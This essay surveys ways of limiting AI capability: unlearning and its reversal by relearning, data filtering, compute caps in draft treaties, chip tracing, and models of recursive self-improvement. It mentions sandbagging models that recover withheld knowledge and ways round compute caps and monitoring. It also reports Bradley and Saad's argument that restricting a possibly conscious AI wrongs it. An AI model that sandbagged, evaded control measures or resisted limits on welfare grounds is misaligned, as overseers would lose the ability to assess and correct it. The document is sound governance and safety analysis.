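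Unlearned knowledge often comes back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers make a model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them and see whether it recovers the others. If the facts are independent, the retraining can't have taught the model the ones it left out, so any that return must have been in the model all along. In a 2024 evaluation by Deeb and Roger, more than 88 per cent of the knowledge returned. Even fine-tuning on an unrelated task can reverse unlearning.

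*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to suppressors, changes inside the model that block the knowledge without erasing it. If so, an unlearned model is often closer to one that refuses to answer than to one that can't. It recovers quickly, much like the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models. Slow recovery is therefore better evidence than a low score that a model lacks the knowledge, and an inspector could measure recovery speed in closed models as well as open ones.

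With the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), the developer steers knowledge of one subject into designated parameters throughout training, then disables those parameters to remove it. In a test on biology articles from Wikipedia, this gave a better balance between losing the subject and keeping everything else than filtering did. The removal also resisted fine-tuning better than ordinary unlearning, but the method made training less efficient.

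### Making a model hard to teach

An open-weight model that has never learned a forbidden subject may still need protection, because a user could train it on that subject. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to block that later learning. Training relies on the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training does not change a parameter whose gradient is zero.

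Let S be the model's score on the forbidden subject. One small training step changes it by about

ΔS ≈ −η × (∇S · g)

where η is the size of the step, g is the gradient of the error on the user's data, and ∇S is the direction in which the forbidden score rises fastest. Ordinary unlearning lowers S but may leave a large gradient in the directions that would raise it again. Li and colleagues try to make the gradient small in those directions.

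The researchers use the fact that many units in a neural network respond to strong positive inputs but hardly at all to negative ones. If a unit's input is far enough below zero, almost no training signal passes back through it. To find the relevant units, they train a throwaway copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and see which units become more active. They then train the original model to push those units' inputs below zero for forbidden text while keeping its other abilities.

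Li and colleagues first showed the weakness of existing unlearning methods by using facts about 20 invented authors that a 2-billion-parameter model had never seen. After unlearning with a method called RMU, the model scored 0.032 on a measure of how much of this material it could reproduce. Further training on facts about the same authors raised the score to 0.257. With another method, NPO, the score rose from 0.112 to 0.326. Before the retraining, both methods had kept at least 95 per cent of the model's normal performance.

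In a separate experiment, blocking the training signal through the most sensitive tenth of units reduced what the model learned by about 24 per cent. The units matter, but most of the learning still took place. The researchers report that their full method resisted retraining better than earlier unlearning methods in several families of models. This is encouraging, though the earlier methods are weak points of comparison. The mathematical argument also covers only one small step of retraining, and a determined user could take thousands.

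### Could a developer withhold skill at AI research?

The ability to do AI research would be especially valuable to remove, because a model without it couldn't help to build a more capable successor. It is also very different from knowledge of virology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

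Some of what an AI researcher knows does fit that description, such as which training methods work, how to divide a large training run among thousands of chips, and which promising ideas have already failed. A developer could filter out papers and code on these subjects. Rathi and Radford's medical results give some reason to think this would have an effect, because their models knew a fair amount of biology but couldn't work out medicine from it. Perhaps a model that programs well but was never trained on texts about machine learning couldn't work out that subject either. But models with 1.8 billion parameters are poor at working things out in general, and a much larger one might be able to do it.

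The strongest reason for doubt is that AI research shares so much with other work. Filtering out medicine made Rathi and Radford's models slightly worse at biology. The fields closest to AI research are programming, statistics and linear algebra, which are among the most useful things a model can learn. A filter strict enough to remove them would bring back Bostrom's problem that a system stunted enough to be safe may be just another piece of dumb software.

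A filter that spared those subjects might miss much of the text that teaches a model machine learning. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text about a subject, which is not always the text that makes a model good at it. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which learned some basic French from stray phrases in the English documents it was trained on. Ordinary programming material probably contains far more machine learning than English web pages contain French.

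Researchers also don't work from memory alone. A model that can read a textbook, write code and run experiments could learn much of the missing subject as it worked. Answering a question from an abstract is much easier than doing research, but the test with biology abstracts shows that filtering can remove facts from a model while leaving it able to understand and use them when someone supplies them. That ability may be most of what a model needs for AI research.

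Filtering would therefore probably leave a model able to do AI research, but slower and less well informed. Filtering might not restrain the developer at all. Rathi and Radford suggest releasing a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, and they found that a developer could put the missing material back fairly efficiently. The trusted users would presumably include the developer's own staff, who are the people most likely to use the model to build its successor.

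A more modest proposal is to withhold only the parts of AI research that would help a model evade control. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI systems. Rathi and Radford suggest doing the same with material about how researchers test and monitor models. Such material is closer to the precise knowledge that filters have removed successfully, but removing it would make the model less useful to people who work on those tests.

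### Wrongful stunting

Limiting an AI's abilities might wrong the AI. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. The fictional company OpenMind builds her around 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma is very probably conscious, and her mental abilities eventually match or exceed those of a normal adult. OpenMind lets these abilities grow only in small steps and rolls back any gain that goes too far. It also impairs in advance her capacity to seek power, improve herself or change her values.

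Bradley and Saad call this wrongful stunting. Limiting a human being's abilities in these ways for other people's benefit would be wrong, and Emma is like a human being in the respects that seem to matter, so OpenMind must justify limiting hers. Stunting is one of ten wrongs on their list, along with deception, confinement and the infliction of suffering. They don't claim that it's impossible to make an AI safe without committing such wrongs, but they think developers should delay creating beings like Emma until they know how.

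The argument depends on Emma's moral status but doesn't require certainty about it. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that a brain emulation is conscious and has interests, and unreasonable to give less than a 1 per cent chance that its interests are comparable to ours. Even a 1 per cent chance would matter on the scale they imagine, because OpenMind at one stage tests copies of Emma for about 10 billion subjective years, and 1 per cent of that is 100 million years.

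The premise is much less secure for language models. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and a poor knowledge of virology is very different from Emma. To extend the argument, Bradley and Saad imagine Antony, a descendant of today's systems with a body, senses, a lasting internal state and other features that some scientific theories associate with consciousness. They also cite a 2023 report that concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious.

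OpenMind might say that it gives Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm. Bradley and Saad answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. The company might instead restrict only the abilities that safety requires, enhance others in return, and lift the limits once Emma is safe. Bradley and Saad reply that choosing which of a person's abilities to develop still violates her autonomy, and that lifting the limits later doesn't excuse having imposed them. But they also say that lifting every limit would be risky even if Emma's values seemed good. Their objection is therefore more persuasive as a reason not to create Emma than as a reason to create her without limits.

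It may also matter whether a developer takes an ability away or never gives it. Unlearning is more like OpenMind's rollback of Emma's progress, in which she loses something she had. A filtered model loses nothing, because it never had the knowledge. Bradley and Saad consider a related defence, that it might be acceptable to create beings designed from the start to welcome their role. They reply that OpenMind can't create Emma this way, since it can shape her values only through long training. That reply is weaker for filtering, because the developer decides what to leave out before training begins.

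Still, it can be wrong never to give an ability. Parents who deliberately kept a child from learning to read would wrong the child without taking anything away, and Bradley and Saad count OpenMind's advance restrictions as stunting too. The ability's worth to the one who lacks it seems to matter more than whether it was removed or never given. Few people would say that not knowing how to make a nerve agent stunts a person's life. The objection to withholding such knowledge from an AI is weak even if the AI has interests, but there is a much stronger objection to preventing a being like Emma from ever improving her own mind.

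## Caps on computing power

Unlike a data filter, which restricts one subject, a cap on compute restricts everything a model might gain from a larger training run, so nobody has to decide which subjects are dangerous. The cap also still applies if a model underperforms on tests on purpose, because that doesn't change how many operations its developer used to train it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but they chose to limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

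### Why compute is easier to limit than intelligence

Regulators can count operations and find the machines that perform them. According to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, but the hardware for training a large model is expensive and extremely hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) shows that the supply depends on very few companies. ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A government can therefore start tracking new chips at a handful of factories.

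More compute has also bought more capability so far. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale and fitted

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, k shows how much extra compute helps, and b rises as developers find better training methods and data. Their average value for k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability. For comparison, the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on this scale is 0.56. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model, but theirs predicts scores on most benchmarks fairly well.

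Developers have relied heavily on this relationship. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and if that growth continues until 2030, developers could use about 3,000 times as much as they do now.

### Aguirre's two caps

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, published the essay *Close the Gates* in 2023 and later expanded it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping training at 10^27 FLOP, counting all the compute that goes into a model's output, and capping the speed at which a system may run at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second, at first with quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof attached to each output.

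Aguirre thinks nobody could control a superintelligence, and that machines as good as people at AI research would probably lead to one quickly. He wants a limit that rival governments can verify, and a count of operations is much clearer than any definition of superintelligence. The cap on speed addresses his concern that such machines could work hundreds of times faster than people.

Neither cap would limit a machine to human level. Proposals to limit a single machine's hardware were meant to match Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain, but the running cap is 1,000 times that estimate. Under the running cap, a model the size of LLaMa-3.1-405B could produce more than 120 million tokens a second, enough for about 12 million copies to write ten tokens a second each.

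Aguirre concedes that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. He writes that a cap probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is quite low. He therefore treats caps as a backstop against superintelligence and relies on licensing and strict liability for less extreme systems. Under strict liability, a developer pays for harm even if the developer wasn't careless. The strictest liability would apply to systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

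### The MIRI draft and current law

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training a model of LLaMa-3.1-405B's size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 36 times that much computation, which Aguirre would only require the developer to report. When the paper came out, developers had already trained several models above the proposed limit, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using such models, since many are open-weight, but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

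Developers would need permission for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. They would have to show inspectors their code and training data beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Developers could train freely below 10^22 FLOP.

The draft also limits unmonitored hardware. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second at full speed. They would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could break the ban only slowly.

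Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before any AI can automate AI research, and want to keep the restrictions for decades if necessary. They describe their figures as guesses and set them low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and could help authoritarian governments, but they think the present race carries a greater risk of both tyranny and extinction.

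Other proposals differ mainly in where they set the caps. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button" at 10^25 FLOP. It also includes *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that has the same training cap as Aguirre's but a running cap ten times lower.

Current law uses compute thresholds to impose duties on developers, without capping the size of training runs. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, address its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. An American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

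| Proposal or law | Duties or monitoring above | Ban above |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP per second |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None listed | 10^25 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster above 16 H100s | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of existing models |
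| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | No ban |

A wrongly set threshold does much less harm when it only triggers duties. If the EU's figure is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to do some unnecessary work. A ban set at the wrong figure either stops useful models or permits dangerous ones. As of late 2026, no government has adopted a hard cap of the kind that Aguirre or MIRI proposes.

### How quickly a fixed cap loses its effect

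A fixed cap on compute would slow the growth of AI capability without setting a ceiling on it. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 a year on their capability scale. Better methods and data would add about 0.3 a year (uncertainty range 0.1 to 0.5) even if training compute stopped growing. Developers who reached the cap would therefore keep improving their models at a little over half the present speed.

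Researchers usually express this improvement as a gain in algorithmic efficiency. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then a cap that starts at F₀ has to follow

F(t) = F₀ / g^t

to hold capability constant for t years. It must halve every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months.

Estimates of g vary greatly. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper led by Ho, put it at 3, and Ho and colleagues' central estimate in 2025 was 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data.

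| Yearly gain | Cap must halve every | A cap of 10^27 FLOP after two years | Time until 10^22 FLOP buys what 10^24 buys now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 4.6 months | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 3 months | 3.9 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 60× | 2 months | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.1 years |

The figures in the last column are a serious problem for the MIRI draft, which leaves runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. If the yearly gain is sixfold and research is unrestricted, developers could use such runs to match today's largest permitted models in under three years without telling anyone.

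Hardware is improving too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. Cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the number of operations a given capability takes, but it lets more people afford them. Together with a threefold annual gain in efficiency, it cuts the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of 3.9 a year. At that rate, a $10 million training run would cost about $11,000 after five years.

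### Why the estimates differ

The threefold estimate comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. It leaves out later methods such as training a model to reason before it answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates close to this one, with halving times of six to eight months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of fourfold a year.

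Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate covers recent models and includes some gains from later training. They first had to work out k, the benefit of extra compute. For this they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because the models in each generation shared the same methods and data. They then found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, which gives

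g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is sensitive to k. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of about 4 and LLaMA 3.1 about 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would mean a fixed cap never lost its effect.

MIRI's figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly developers cut the compute needed for something a model can already do. For each of several levels on a capability index, the analysis fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. But the rates for individual levels range from twofold to nearly 30,000-fold a year, and some lines are based on only two models. The author's own guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

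In the comments on the longer LessWrong version, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic objected that two wasteful models, LLaMa-3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had made later progress look faster than it was. The author removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that objection but still preferred the median. For one level, the critic even predicted a nearly 13-fold drop over the following year. The median is therefore more credible than the 60 in the title.

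*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that efficiency gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the training run. In runs of about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements tested together cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 8. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, switching from the older LSTM network to the transformer used in today's language models cuts it by an estimated factor of 352. If so, some apparent progress comes from applying old ideas in larger runs, and a cap would hold back that part. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the larger figure is an extrapolation across four orders of magnitude.

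Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the gain in efficiency comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Its best guess is that the gain is 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. At that rate, a cap on computing power would have to halve every 3.6 months to hold capability at the same level.

The right estimate depends on where the cap is. Catch-up matters most when the cap is below existing models, as in the MIRI draft, because developers can copy known methods and learn from those models. A cap above every existing model is meant to prevent models nobody has built, so catch-up doesn't apply and the sixfold estimate is more relevant than MIRI's, though still very uncertain.

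### Ways round a training cap

Developers can also get better answers from a model by using more compute when they run it. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far better on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness at maximum effort than at low effort, with no further training. Aguirre's running cap would limit this, though only at a very high level. Scher and colleagues set no such cap. They argue that governments should act before anyone trains a system that is dangerous to run, because afterwards inspectors would have to control its use as well, which would be much more intrusive.

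Another way round the cap is distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and needed about 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the teacher's share. A regulator could add it to the student's total, but would then need to know where all the training data came from. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors have access to the data only for runs above 10^22 FLOP. Distillation is much less useful for going beyond the best existing model, since no stronger teacher is available.

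Developers might also split a training run across many sites. Large runs have needed very fast connections between chips, which is one reason data centres are so big, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that methods for training over slower connections are improving. A hundred clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, could together perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they lost no time to communication. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but an inspector would still have to discover that the sites were cooperating.

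### Lower caps and hidden chips

The cap could be lowered repeatedly as efficiency improves. Aguirre describes his figures as adjustable, and the MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days. A longer change would need approval from both the United States and China. If the cap had to be halved every three months, the two governments would have to agree on a new figure four times a year.

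A lower cap is also harder to enforce, because a smaller facility can break it. The times below assume that every H100 runs at full speed. Real training runs might reach about half that speed, which would double the times.

| Facility | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary cooling | 4 months | 320 years |
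| 1,000 H100s | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 H100s | A large water-cooled plant, unusual for the building's size | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 H100s | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most facilities of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to hide them. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed every smaller one in the sample. Such detection is good enough to enforce a 10^27 cap in most cases, but not nearly good enough for a 10^24 cap, which the owner of a single container could break in a few months. The lower cap gives more protection against dangerous models but depends much more on tracing individual chips.

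Tracing new chips is feasible because so few factories make them, but tracing existing chips is harder. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s in one place could reach even Aguirre's cap in 12 days, although hiding a facility that size would be extraordinarily difficult.

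Security features inside chips could make enforcement easier. Aguirre suggests that a chip should stop working after a certain number of operations unless a regulator renews its licence, and should connect only to other chips on an approved list. A regulator could check its location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within t seconds is at most

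d = c × t / 2

away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip within 300 kilometres.

Aguirre says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. Scher and colleagues consider the security of today's chips too limited and would rely on inspectors with physical access, at least at first. Their caution seems justified, because the controls would have to withstand tampering by governments that own the chips and have years to take them apart, whereas a phone maker only has to stop thieves.

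As of July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten thought that close monitoring of declared facilities was technically feasible, partly because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. But researchers had not finalised the methods, and it was unclear whether outside measurements could verify every chip that lacks built-in security. The analysis excludes consumer graphics cards and does not cover legal or commercial obstacles.

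Consumer hardware would become important if efficiency kept improving. Even at the slowest rate, threefold a year, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^21 in a little over six years. A single H100 can perform that many operations in 12 days. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary people's computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Limits on research into algorithms

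To avoid that outcome, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable for a given amount of compute. They worry about sudden advances as well as steady ones. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another such discovery could make a cap obsolete with little warning. A new approach that didn't depend on large neural networks might need so little compute that it would fall below any cap.

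Inspectors would look for forbidden research by interviewing scientists, protecting whistleblowers and checking approved training runs for unfamiliar methods. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They would allow exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Research is nevertheless much harder to inspect than hardware, because a useful experiment may fit on a cluster that nobody monitors. If Epoch AI is right about the importance of data, inspectors would also have to restrict work that looks like ordinary editing and cleaning of text. The draft counts selecting and generating training data as a method of building advanced models, but any programmer can do some of this work.

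A compute cap would slow gains in efficiency a little, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers under a cap couldn't run the large ones. Nobody has measured how much a research ban would slow these gains. Koopmanschap and Barten list this as a question for future work.

The case for inspecting researchers also depends on people doing the research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI systems might take over much of this work fairly early, which could make efficiency improve even faster. Inspectors could then no longer rely on interviews with a few thousand scientists, and would have to find out what the permitted models were doing on the permitted chips.

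## Limiting a system that improves itself

If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement may speed up the next. People enforcing an inhibitor would then have less and less time to react. How quickly that time shrinks depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

### A model of the feedback

A simple equation for recursive self-improvement is

dI/dt = k × I^p

where I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the overall speed, and p shows how much a more intelligent system speeds up its own improvement. The equation assumes that a single number can measure intelligence, which is doubtful, but it makes the effect of different limits easy to compare.

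When p is below 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When p equals 1, growth is exponential and intelligence doubles every (ln 2)/k years. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation reaches infinity after

t = 1 / ((p − 1) × k × I₀^(p−1))

years, where I₀ is the starting level. No machine can be infinitely intelligent, so this means only that growth would keep accelerating until something outside the equation stopped it, such as a shortage of chips. An intelligence explosion of the kind Good predicted is the case with p above 1.

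In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort grows in proportion to I^m and recalcitrance in proportion to I^n, where I is intelligence, then the rate of change is proportional to I^p, with p = m − n. A machine that did all its own research might have an m of 1 or more, but p could still be below 1 if each improvement were much harder to find than the one before.

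An inhibitor that slows research without changing this feedback lowers k. The time it takes to grow from one level to another is

T = (1/k) × ∫ dI / I^p

with the integral running from the first level to the second. Since k is outside the integral, halving it doubles the waiting time whatever p is. The table starts from a level of 1, with k equal to 1 per year.

| p | Years to grow tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold | Thousandfold with k halved |
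|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 18 | 61 | 122 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.998 |

When p is 2, halving k postpones the explosion from the end of the first year to the end of the second. A strict rate limit caps the yearly gain at some amount r, which turns the explosion into steady growth for as long as somebody can enforce the limit. Growing tenfold from a level of 1 then takes 9/r years, but the system still passes every level eventually, so stopping the growth requires a limit on the level itself.

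A compulsory delay is another kind of rate limit. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with a delay between an improvement in capability and the faster research that results. If developers had to test every new model for three months before using it to build the next one, there could be at most four rounds of improvement a year. If each round brought a finite gain, intelligence couldn't reach infinity in a finite time even with p above 1, though four very large gains could still be dangerous.

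Early self-improving programs behaved as if p were well below 1. In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) recalls that Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko seemed to work well at first but then stalled. Decades of such failures led many researchers to call the idea of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall disagrees because science as a whole keeps learning with no obvious upper bound, even though every scientist has limits. He argues that if engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that does what the scientific community does.

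Hall also suggests that the average human mind may be just below the level at which unlimited improvement becomes possible. A fast machine with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself without limit. If he is right, that would be a good reason to set a level limit at average human ability. But the evidence is thin, and is mainly that research scientists tend to have high IQs. Hall thought unlimited improvement would need a community of machines at that level, so he expected it to be slow. Today a developer can create such a community by running many copies of one model.

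### The cost of a late response

Suppose that capability doubles every D months, and that people need T months to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out. Capability meanwhile grows by a factor of

2^(T/D)

If a system's capability must never pass a ceiling, the alarm has to go off before that capability reaches the ceiling divided by this factor. The figures below are illustrative and use a response time of six months.

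| Doubling time | Growth during the response | Highest safe level for the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 55% of the ceiling |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 35% of the ceiling |
| 1 month | 64 times | 1.6% of the ceiling |

The first two doubling times are roughly the slow and fast ends of METR's trend for time horizons, and the third is invented. A time horizon isn't a measure of intelligence, so intelligence needn't double when the time horizon does.

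With a doubling time of one month, the alarm would stop systems far weaker than the ones it was meant to prevent, and people would lose most of the benefits of the permitted range. A faster response avoids some of this loss. Only the ratio of the response time T to the doubling time D matters, so halving T helps as much as doubling D. The American government suspended exports of Fable 5 three days after its release, and even capability that doubles every month would grow by only 7 per cent in that time.

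The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which is true only when p equals 1. If p is 2 and the first doubling takes four months, the second takes two and the third takes one. Capability then quadruples in six months, instead of growing 2.8-fold, and the equation reaches infinity two months later. Officials who planned their response around the first doubling would have too small a margin.

### How strong the feedback is now

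Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. It warns that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

The company has also built an index of how much of its research is done by AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that Anthropic sorted its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of this work under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published the totals but not the list of tasks, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

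A large share of the work can mean a small gain in speed. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. To double the pace in this way, AI would have to take over half the work and do it in no time. The index may therefore rise a long way before research becomes dramatically faster, and then the speed could increase quickly. At 90 per cent, the same formula gives a tenfold gain.

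The Decoder describes a METR study that tested how much AI agents could add to work that people had already done well. The study used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that each further 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours and cost about $2,500. It gave six AI models the already optimised program and a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions.

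*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent looking for improvements to a robot that can pick apples only up to a certain height. In the speedrun, people had already found most of the easy improvements. Agents might do much better on a neglected program, but the gains would shrink once they had made all the improvements they could. For feedback to continue, better models must also be able to make harder improvements.

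#### The threshold for acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. They apply the growth equation to algorithmic efficiency, holding computing power and the number of researchers constant. In their basic model

p = s + c × e

where s measures how past gains in efficiency affect the search for new ones, c how much better AI speeds up that search, and e how much greater efficiency improves AI. All three are elasticities, so c, for example, is the percentage by which the search speeds up when AI capability rises by 1 per cent. In most industries s is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The product c × e has to make up the difference.

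Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on Epoch AI's index and calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent. Over ten points, gains of 9 per cent would make research about 2.4 times as productive, and gains of 15 per cent about 4 times. They conclude that AI has probably not reached the threshold, but the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out AI reaching the threshold soon.

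The calculation relies heavily on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In METR's (2026) note on the paper, two of its co-authors call the estimates "very loose" and a first draft. They list several ways an acceleration might stall, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

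#### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI research requires both thinking and computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one can replace the other. When σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. When it is below 1, extra thinking helps less and less unless experiments increase too.

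In their model, if σ is below 1, AI researchers can't set off an explosion with a fixed supply of computing power unless past discoveries made new ones so much easier that human researchers would have caused one anyway. Whitfill and Wu find this exception fairly implausible. A cap on the computing power available for experiments would then be an effective inhibitor on self-improvement. If σ is above 1, AI researchers could partly get round the cap by choosing their experiments better.

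Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of computing power to staff as the relative prices of the two changed. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, well above 1.

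They then assumed that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models. Such experiments become more expensive as models grow, even while each operation becomes cheaper. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that thinking can't replace these experiments at all.

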